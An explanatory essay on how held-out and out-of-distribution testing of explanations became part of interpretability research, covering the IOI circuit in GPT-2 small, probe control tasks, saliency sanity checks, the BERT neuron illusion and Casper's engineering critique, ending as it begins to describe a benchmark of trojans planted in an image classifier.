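# How held-out and out-of-distribution validation entered interpretability research norms

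## What does it mean to validate an explanation on new data?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody specifies what any of them should do. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. The explanations they produce are claims about what part of a network does, or how the network produces some behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, one strand of this work, explains a network's behaviour through its internal components and their interactions.

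Researchers find an explanation by observing a network, and often intervening on it, using a particular set of inputs called the discovery data. Their claims usually extend well beyond those inputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a broad review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". They divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions, which they treat as hypotheses until validated. One form of validation is to test whether an explanation still holds on new data, meaning inputs that played no part in finding it.

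### Circuits, probes and SAE features

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. The evidence usually comes from interventions such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal value with its value from another input and observes how the output changes. If replacing a component's value damages the behaviour, the researcher includes that component in the circuit.

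A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, the internal values the network computes on a given input. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a film review is positive, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that learns to represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary. To explain what a feature stands for, someone typically reads the texts that activate it most and writes a short description, such as "names of rivers", which serves as the explanation.

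All of these depend on the data used to produce them. A probe can learn to detect whatever happens to accompany the property in its training examples. An SAE's dictionary varies with its training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on a language model's general training text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

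### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most studied circuits in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers still use the task as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

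Wang and colleagues generated many such sentences from 15 templates, which were fixed sentence patterns with slots for names and usually a place and an object. They filled the slots at random, drawing the names from a list of 100 English first names. Each template had two versions, one where the right answer was the first name in the sentence and one where it was the second.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its value on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. After finding the heads whose replacement changed this difference most, they looked for the heads that fed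 into those, and so on.

They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. They argued that it implements a simple algorithm that lists the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. Duplicate token heads detect the repetition, S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name (S is for subject), and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The other classes support or oppose this process. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because a group of backup heads took over.

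Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on given inputs. They disabled all attention heads outside the circuit by replacing each one's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56. The circuit's differed from it by 0.46, or 13 per cent, so they credit the circuit with 87 per cent of the model's performance.

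The researchers also ran a harsher test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should still behave alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst possible removals found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. The circuit therefore misses something the model uses, even on the kind of prompt used to find it. Other severe interventions include causal scrubbing, which resamples the activations an explanation treats as irrelevant. These interventions test an explanation harder, but they run on whatever prompts the researcher supplies, so they don't by themselves show whether it holds on new data.

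### Discovery data, held-out data and shifted data

A test on discovery data checks an explanation against the inputs a researcher used to find or tune it. A test on held-out data uses other inputs of the same kind. A test on shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data uses inputs that differ systematically from the discovery data.

The 87 per cent figure falls between a discovery-data test and a held-out test. Wang and colleagues used one generator to produce both the prompts for finding the circuit and the prompts for scoring it, so the two sets shared sentence patterns even if no sentence appeared in both. A formal held-out split would probably have given a similar number, since the effect is large and the generator can fill its slots in millions of ways. The figure does not measure how the circuit performs on sentences outside the 15 templates, where other researchers later tested it.

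Wang and colleagues did go beyond their templates in places. They ran some of the heads on sequences of random tokens (the word pieces a model reads) and found that the heads they had named for attending to the previous token did so there too. This is a good test of part of the explanation on shifted data. They also used the explanation to design sentences that should confuse the model. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. So they added a short sentence about Mary having a good day between the words that introduce John and Mary and the words in which John hands over some milk. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent in control sentences that repeated John instead.

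That result partly supports the explanation, since the weakness predicted from the circuit was there. But the three-step algorithm, taken literally, has no name left to output on such a sentence, and GPT-2 small still ranked the right name higher about 77 per cent of the time, so something beyond the algorithm must be involved. Wang and colleagues say that these sentences are beyond the scope of their analysis and leave the circuit's behaviour on them to future work.

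More recent work separates discovery data from test data from the start. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent whether a noun names a living thing, finds each circuit on 500 examples and scores it on the remaining ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, supplies separate data for finding a circuit, tuning the method and testing, plus a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

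Whether unseen names are held-out or shifted data depends on the claim being tested. If a circuit supposedly handles English first names in general, a new first name is held-out data, while surnames or names in another script are shifted data. The distinction is only as clear as the explanation's stated scope, and many explanations have no stated scope. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists "the mechanism generalises beyond tested prompts" among the claims that researchers commonly imply without the evidence to support them.

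### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a researcher scores each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by patching it on a batch of prompts and averaging the change in the logit difference. Suppose that no head has any effect and that each score has a standard error of 0.1. Most scores will then fall within 0.2 of zero, but the largest will still be about 0.26, because the highest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. On its own, a score of 0.26 looks convincing, since a single head chosen in advance would reach it by luck only about once in 200 tries.

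The researcher now runs the winning head on fresh prompts. Its original high score was luck, so its new score averages zero. Keeping the top 26 heads instead of one would not have helped, because they would average about 0.14 each on the discovery prompts and zero on the fresh ones.

Besides testing on fresh prompts, the researcher could apply a standard correction for making 144 comparisons at once and take a head seriously only if it scored at least about 0.36. Using a hundred times as many discovery prompts would also help, because it would shrink the highest score to about 0.026.

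Suppose another head has a real effect, but it simply copies whichever name comes first. Every discovery prompt follows the pattern "When [A] and [B] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", in which the first name is always the answer, and the head adds 1.0 to the logit difference. It adds 1.0 again on fresh prompts that use the same template with new names, so more data of that kind will never show that the head relies on position. If the first two names are swapped, so that the sentence begins "When [B] and [A] went", the head promotes the wrong name.

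| Invented head | Discovery prompts | Fresh prompts, same template | Names reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, the luckiest of 144 | 0.26 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Copies the first name | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Copies the name that occurs once | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Held-out data protects against explanations that fit by chance, and shifted data protects against explanations that rely on regularities the discovery data happens to share. Wang and colleagues blocked the first-name shortcut by writing every template in both orders, but other regularities remain. In all 15 templates the right answer occurs exactly once before the blank, so a head that copies the unrepeated name is right every time. Showing where that rule fails requires an input that breaks the pattern, such as the sentence about Mary's good day.

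Chance findings like the lucky head also occur in real data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found brain regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The interpretability version used BERT, a Google language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated many summary measures of its activations with the sentences' sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers expect a correction for multiple comparisons to remove them.

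But they also trained a probe on the same random network, and it predicted sentiment with some success under cross-validation, which scores a probe on examples held out from its training. This is probably because even a random network passes along information about the words it receives, so the probe can read sentiment there. The error would be to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment. Held-out data did not expose that error, but comparing a trained network with a random one would.

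A good score also doesn't single out one explanation. In the IOI experiments of *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, one automatic method produced a circuit that was as faithful as those from other methods but contained none of the heads usually credited with the task. Two explanations can match the model equally well on the tested prompts and still disagree about others. Testing them on other prompts can help distinguish them, though passing those tests would not guarantee a unique explanation either.

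### What else a researcher can hold out

Individual prompts are the easiest and most obvious thing to hold out. A researcher with 15 templates could find a circuit on 12 of them and score it on the other three. Researchers can also change the topic, for example by training a sentiment probe on film reviews and testing it on restaurant reviews. They can hold out whole tasks too. Mueller and colleagues included two kinds of multiple-choice question in their benchmark because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them, and warn that continually working on the same tasks can tune methods to a narrow set of inputs.

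An explanation can also be validated on new models. Many papers study one network and then talk about language models in general. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would justify that step. He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using four model sizes and nine training seeds for each size (a seed fixes the random starting point of a training run). These heads emerged at about the same point in training across seeds and sizes, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied much more.

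Trott's result bears on how researchers should phrase an explanation. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers can test a claim such as "some heads in the later layers copy names to the output" on other networks, but not a list of 26 head numbers from GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the answer, but not all of those heads attended to the two names as the name movers in GPT-2 small had.

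### A different problem with the same name

In interpretability, "out-of-distribution" also describes a problem that has little to do with testing explanations on new data. Many methods explain a single prediction by deleting or replacing parts of the input and recording how much the model's confidence drops. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the edited inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

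One example is a model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure how much a word matters, the method replaces it with a placeholder token. The model never saw that token during this training, so its response, and therefore the importance score, depends largely on the model's prior state and random seed. People who read the score, however, expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

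Hase and colleagues proposed also training the model on such inputs, by adding to every batch a copy with most of the words randomly removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made models more robust to missing words, by up to 22.9 points. It also often made the explanations score worse. They take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores, since it is easier to find words whose removal pushes a model's confidence to an extreme when the resulting inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

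In that case the unfamiliar input is an accident of measurement that researchers want to get rid of. A shifted-data test uses unfamiliar inputs deliberately, and they are usually sentences that somebody might actually write. Both matter when testing a circuit on new data, because scoring a circuit means disabling the rest of the network, and a crude way of doing that can push the remaining parts into states they never normally reach. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results, which is partly why they used averages over sentences from the same template instead. Those averages need sentences that line up word for word, which is why every name, place and object in their lists is a single token long. Ordinary prose does not line up like that, so anyone who wants to score the IOI circuit on it must first choose another way of switching off the other heads.

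## Who first asked for explanations to be tested, and did they ask for new data?

Between 2016 and 2020, before Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit in 2022, critics asked interpretability researchers for clear definitions, experiments with people, comparisons with random networks, and hypotheses precise enough to be proven false. None of them made new data a general requirement. The clearest early call for new data came in 2021 from a group at Google, who had found that their descriptions of a network's neurons changed with the text they fed it.

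### Definitions and experiments with people

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning papers called models interpretable without explaining what they meant, so that the claims could have a "quasi-scientific character". Sometimes the word meant that a person could follow how the model works, and sometimes that a person could extract useful information from a trained model without learning how it works. Lipton called the second meaning post-hoc interpretability. An example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most influence the model's output.

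Lipton wanted researchers to define interpretability before claiming to achieve it. He also wanted anyone offering post-hoc explanations to state their objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it, since an explanation tuned to satisfy people can be plausible but misleading.

The essay discusses unfamiliar data, but as a problem for models. Lipton's example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed care, patients with asthma would get less of it and the prediction would no longer be true. Lipton argued that people want interpretations because ordinary test scores miss such failures. He did not ask whether an interpretation would still hold if the data changed, although he warned that moving a single pixel can produce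 a very different saliency map.

A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described the field's usual standard as "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it. The most demanding is an experiment with real users doing real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help. A less demanding level gives ordinary people a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and scores a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as how few variables a model uses. This level is appropriate once human experiments have shown that the stand-in is a good one. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended that researchers choose the level that matches their claim.

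One of the tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested, forward simulation, comes close to a test on new data. A person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. This is a held-out test if the input was not used to produce the explanation. But they did not require that, and their concern about generalisation was mostly whether a method that helps in one application would help in another.

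### Random networks and random labels

Saliency maps are persuasive partly because they tend to highlight what a person would highlight. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. In one check they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network learned should change a great deal in both cases.

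Randomising the weights changed the maps from the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and from GradCAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. It hardly changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, its map of a bird still looked like the bird, but its scores no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for the prediction and which against. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later review, counts only two methods as having fully passed.

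The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that outlines shapes without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units are active in the small patch around it. That pattern changes wherever the image has an edge. People then take the object's outline as evidence that the network used the object.

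These checks change the network and keep the images the same. They can show that a method is unfit for explaining what a network learned, but a method that passes may still give explanations that hold for one set of images and fail for another.

### Control tasks for probes

Probes raised a similar doubt, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had from the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. Then they trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had one random tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

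They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were about equally good by the usual measure, accuracy on the real tags, but the second did nearly as well on the random tags, which had no linguistic content.

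Hewitt and Liang's 92.8 per cent was already a held-out score, because they trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences from a standard collection of English text and tested them on separate sentences. The score is that high because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. They point out that narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy, the usual guard against overfitting, was therefore not enough. Holding out whole words would have helped, since a probe cannot memorise the tag of a word that is missing from its training data.

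The control also changed how they read an earlier finding. Probes on ELMo's first layer are slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech than probes on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but have lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The higher accuracy might mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Their alternative explanation is that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, and that the probes exploit this.

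Other researchers agreed that controls were needed but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always gets the same label in a control task, so the best possible model of the control task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a new kind of probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. That score would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The researchers came to doubt that a high score on random labels must be due to the probe itself.

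### Hypotheses that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, presented two case studies, one on the trouble with saliency maps and the other on the habit of explaining a network through single neurons. They described a neuron that became well known for tracking sentiment, and later work in which disabling it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. They also warned about judging a neuron by an input constructed to activate it as strongly as possible. If a neuron responds to images of random static, the constructed input may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most.

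They mainly recommended stating hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and they showed how to improve one step by step. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network) is too vague to refute. A much better version predicts that disabling neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network stores curves in combinations of neurons. If so, disabling the right combination should reduce accuracy more than disabling single neurons.

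They also asked researchers to distrust attractive pictures, quantify their claims, and run human tests of any method meant to help people. They wanted researchers to show where a chosen example falls among all the examples, which guards against cherry-picking, but they did not ask for new data. A researcher could follow all of this advice and still test a hypothesis on the images that suggested it.

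### One neuron and four collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in BERT by reading the sentences that activated each neuron most, as researchers now do with SAE features. In pilot experiments, many neurons had clear meanings on one dataset, but the team found by accident that many of those meanings disappeared on another.

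Neuron 221 in the final layer is their main example. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from online novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have described the neuron as a detector of questions about songs.

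For the full experiment they used 624,712 sentences: 164,246 from Quora, 58,645 from the question-answering dataset, 203,736 from Wikipedia more broadly and 198,085 from the novels. They used the standard version of BERT without further training. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw, such as a shared topic or grammatical form. Each set held the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that scored highest along a random direction (a random weighted mix of all the neurons), or ten picked at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-scoring or random.

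| Set of ten sentences | Sets annotated | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

So the patterns were not simply imagined, but random directions produced them as often as neurons did. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, but that average probably comes from very few neurons. They report annotating 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate collections also add up to 25, with only five from Quora, so it seems at most five neurons had a set from every collection.

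They gave three causes, one of which is that each collection covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only BERT's representation of it. The collections therefore occupy different regions of activation space, and a neuron's highest-scoring sentences come from a different region in each collection.

This explains why the patterns differ between collections, but not why they appear at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute them to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. The top sentences for any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic whether or not the neuron is related to it. To check this, they measured the extent to which the top sentences were as similar to each other as to their nearest neighbours. This overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and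 0.010 where they had not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The remaining cause is the annotators. One recorded an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6, which suggests that some patterns depended more on the annotator than on the sentences.

They took 915 common word pieces and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a BERT neuron's activation rose through five equal bands. By chance, this would happen for 1.7 per cent of the pairs of neuron and word piece in any one collection. It happened for 23 to 30 per cent of pairs in a single collection and for 1.9 per cent in all four, where chance would give less than one in a million. Most of these relationships therefore held in only some of the collections, but a small share held in all four, and the paper does not conclude that BERT's neurons are meaningless.

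They advised running interpretability experiments on several datasets, which amounts to testing on shifted data. Held-out Quora questions would probably have pointed to songs again. The evidence covers only one model and mostly its final layer, with an informal look at two earlier ones.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) accepts the advice about datasets and adds that the illusion also came from looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. This shows whether those inputs fit a description, but not whether other inputs that fit it also activate the neuron. Researchers could have tested whether neuron 221 responds to questions about songs in general using only the Quora data, which might have revealed some of the illusion.

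### Scoring explanations on unfamiliar reviews

Researchers had already checked whether written explanations still make sense on unfamiliar data. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis, describes a model that labels how two sentences relate and writes an explanation for its label. Its author read the model's output on the first 100 examples from each of two other datasets. When the label was right, the explanation was correct 30.64 per cent of the time on one dataset and 1.92 per cent on the other, where most explanations were nonsense or off topic. This measures whether an explanation is correct, not whether it describes how the model chose its label.

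Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) studied faithfulness in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They used six review datasets: two of films, one from Yelp, and three of Amazon products (digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments). They trained BERT to classify sentiment on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and two others without retraining. For each prediction, five methods scored how much each word mattered, and a baseline assigned scores at random.

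They measured faithfulness in two ways, both by deleting words. Suppose a model gives a review a 90 per cent probability of being positive, and gives a blank input 50 per cent. If the probability is 80 per cent with only the words a method chose, those words preserve three quarters of the 40-point difference, so their sufficiency is 0.75. If it is 70 per cent without those words, deleting them removes half the difference, so their comprehensiveness is 0.5. The researchers averaged each measure over the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

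They expected faithfulness to fall on unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases it rose. The scores for random words often rose too. By a count of their published results, random words scored higher on comprehensiveness in 10 of the 12 tests on unfamiliar data than on the data the model was trained on, and higher on sufficiency in four. The sufficiency scores for the model trained on Yelp show the problem:

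| How the words were chosen | Yelp (training domain) | Film-review sentences (SST) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| At random | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Scaled attention minus random | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Scaled attention, which multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients, has its highest raw score on the film-review sentences but does worst there relative to random words. Integrated gradients scores 0.41 on these sentences, well above 0.25, but random words also score 0.41.

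This is why Chrysostomou and Aletras called for a random baseline. They recommended trusting a method on unfamiliar data only if it beats random scores, and trusting it more the wider the margin. Only scaled attention beat random scores in every test. It is less clear why random words score better on unfamiliar reviews, but part of the reason may be the unfamiliar-input problem that Hase and colleagues described a year earlier.

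They also tested models that select some of a review's words and classify the review from those words alone. These models lost accuracy on unfamiliar reviews, as ordinary models do, but one was statistically indistinguishable from a full-text counterpart in 9 of the 12 tests.

The data in this study is unfamiliar to the model, and the methods produce a new explanation for every review. Unlike the description of neuron 221, these explanations are not carried over from one dataset to another. The study tests whether a method for producing explanations keeps working. Its lesson for tests of circuits and probes is that a faithfulness score can rise on shifted data without the explanation being any better.

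### What researchers studying network internals took up

The early critics knew each other's work, and some worked together. Been Kim co-wrote both the 2017 proposal for three levels of evaluation and the 2018 saliency checks. Leavitt and Morcos thank Kim for comments, as do Bolukbasi and colleagues.

The phrase "interpretability illusion" spread among researchers who study networks' internal parts. Two papers from 2023 have it in their full titles and cite both the BERT study and the saliency checks. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses it for a different problem, in activation patching. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* is about explanations that fail on new data, and Adam Pearce, one of the BERT researchers, appears in its acknowledgements.

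*N2G* (2023) and its follow-up *Neuron to Graph* (2023) automatically generate descriptions of neurons from the texts that activate them most. Both acknowledge that a single dataset may show only some of what a neuron responds to, and cite Bolukbasi and colleagues on the need for varied data.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives reasons why its findings might avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general. It also uses the Pile, a large mixture of smaller text collections, and each set of top-activating prompts came from at least two of those collections. This gives some protection, but less than finding a description on one collection and testing it on another, and the researchers acknowledge that the illusion could still occur.

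Control tasks became a regular part of probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a standard method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them with held-out data. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched in. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, trained control probes on the shuffled labels, and scored both sets of probes on data held out from training. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

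Researchers also still make the broader request for claims that could turn out false. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

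## What did the engineering critique of 2022 and 2023 demand?

In 2022 and 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, and several co-authors argued that an explanation of a neural network is good only if someone can use it, for example to find or fix a bug. They therefore called for tests on new data more directly than most earlier critics had. An engineer can run the network on the inputs they already have and look at the outputs, so an explanation that covers only those inputs adds little. An explanation is more useful if it predicts what the network will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

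### Explanations as hypotheses

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho, Casper and a colleague (2022) reviewed over 300 works on explaining the insides of neural networks, from single weights and neurons to subnetworks. They concluded that interpretability research "produces few tools and insights that are useful in the real world", and partly blamed the way researchers evaluate explanations.

Räuker and colleagues argued that interpretability methods produce hypotheses, which researchers too often present as conclusions. Suppose someone synthesises an image that strongly activates a neuron, and thinks it looks like X. The claim that the neuron detects X is still a guess. A better test is to predict that the neuron will respond more to inputs that contain X, and then check. Räuker and colleagues thought this valuable but not ideal, because they wanted people to do something useful with the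 explanation.

They also wrote that an interpretation is valid only on the data distribution researchers tested it on, and cited the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues as a warning against extrapolating. A researcher could obey this rule by narrowing the claim instead of collecting new data, for example by claiming only that GPT-2 small uses these 26 heads on sentences built from these 15 templates. The pressure to test more widely comes from the demand for usefulness, since few people need an explanation that covers only 15 templates.

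Räuker and colleagues called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". It makes methods look better than they are and may steer the field towards methods that explain only simple things. As evidence that it is pervasive, they gave examples of methods that had worked well on only a fraction of cases, but they did not count how many papers cherry-pick. They proposed testing methods on tasks chosen at random or by someone trying to make the method fail. A circuits researcher could try to explain randomly chosen neurons inside a circuit, or look for the circuit behind a randomly chosen subtask. Holding out tasks in this way is a stricter test than holding out prompts for a task the researcher picked.

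The critics wanted methods that find failures nobody has thought of yet, which a method tied to one dataset can't do. They argued, for example, that no dataset contains every kind of offensive sentence, but people can usually recognise one, so a tool that generates candidates for them to judge would help. They also wanted benchmarks, and suggested planting flaws in a network and measuring how well a method helps people find them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had proposed debugging tasks of this kind in 2021.

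### The dog neuron

Casper developed the argument in 2023 in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of 12 blog posts. In one post's example, a researcher makes a picture of what a neuron in an image classifier responds to, sees dogs in it, and announces that the neuron detects dogs. Casper called this intuition. The claim may be a good hypothesis, but the researcher hasn't tested it.

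Next the researcher runs some images through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. The hypothesis could have failed this quantitative test, but Casper still thought the test was too weak, because a neuron whose activity correlates with dogs could be doing something more complicated.

Then the researcher removes the neuron. The network can no longer classify dogs, even in out-of-distribution images, but does as well as before on everything else. Casper accepted this as good evidence. It shows that the network depends on the neuron, and that this dependence extends beyond the images that suggested the idea.

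Casper accepted three kinds of evidence that an interpretability tool is useful:

- It helps people make new predictions about how the network will handle out-of-distribution inputs. This includes designing inputs that fool the network and discovering planted bugs.
- It helps people control the network, for example by guiding edits that remove a bug or change a behaviour.
- It lets people replace the network with something simpler that does the same job, such as a short program or a decision tree.

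Only the first of these requires new data. A researcher could edit a network, or replace it with a program, and check the result on the same inputs that suggested the explanation. The dog neuron example involves an edit, and Casper had to add the unfamiliar dogs as a separate condition. The example also leaves open how unfamiliar the dogs should be. Photographs of rare breeds would be a mild shift and cartoon dogs a severe one, and a neuron might pass one test and fail the other.

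A correct explanation can also fail the removal test. Disabling the name mover heads in the IOI circuit hurt performance little because backup heads took over. By the dog-neuron standard, that result would count against the claim that the name movers copy the answer, although Wang and colleagues had other good evidence for it.

In a later post, Casper applied the critique to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers had not explained how they chose the tasks they studied, so readers could not tell whether they had tried several and reported only the ones that worked. Casper asked them to start explaining their choices, and also published a challenge built on two small networks, one trained on images of handwritten digits and the other a single-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models). Contestants had to use each network's internals to work out the rule that had produced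 its training labels. Because Casper set the tasks, contestants could not choose ones that were easy to explain.

### Four papers from NeurIPS 2021

To give an unbiased sense of the field, Casper searched the titles of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest AI conferences, for "interpretability". This was the latest year with a full list of papers. The search found four papers, and Casper judged that none had evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling.

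One paper studied which training images most influence how a type of generative model handles a test image. It reported a sanity check, a comparison of similar-looking images and a weak result on spotting anomalies. Another introduced a logical language for describing models, but its experiments measured only how long a computer took to check statements about decision trees. A third made vision transformers faster by skipping redundant parts of an image, and called its maps of the important parts "obviously" better than those from other methods. The last trained networks to have cleaner saliency maps. It measured the maps properly but compared its method with a random baseline rather than with earlier methods.

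Four papers can show very little about interpretability research, a field in which a database that Casper cited lists 5,199 papers. Even if the four were a random sample, finding none that met the standard would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with up to 53 per cent of the field's papers meeting it. They weren't a random sample, because Casper selected them by a word in the title, and one was hardly about neural networks. Casper was also the only judge, but tried no other selection rule, which is a fair answer to a charge of cherry-picking. The check was about practical value, so it can't be used to estimate how many papers tested their explanations on new data.

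### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built the kind of benchmark called for in the survey. They planted trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a bug that makes the network give a particular wrong answer whenever a particular trigger is present. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can tell whether an explanation of the bug is right.

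They started with ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of a collection called ImageNet. Then they trained it further on data that they had partly corrupted. There were 12 triggers of three types:

- Four were small patches pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four were visual styles applied to the whole photograph. Giving any photograph the texture of elephant skin made the network answer "ice cream".
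- Four were ordinary objects that already appeared in some photographs. The researchers simply changed the labels on those photographs, so that a fork, for example, meant "cicada".

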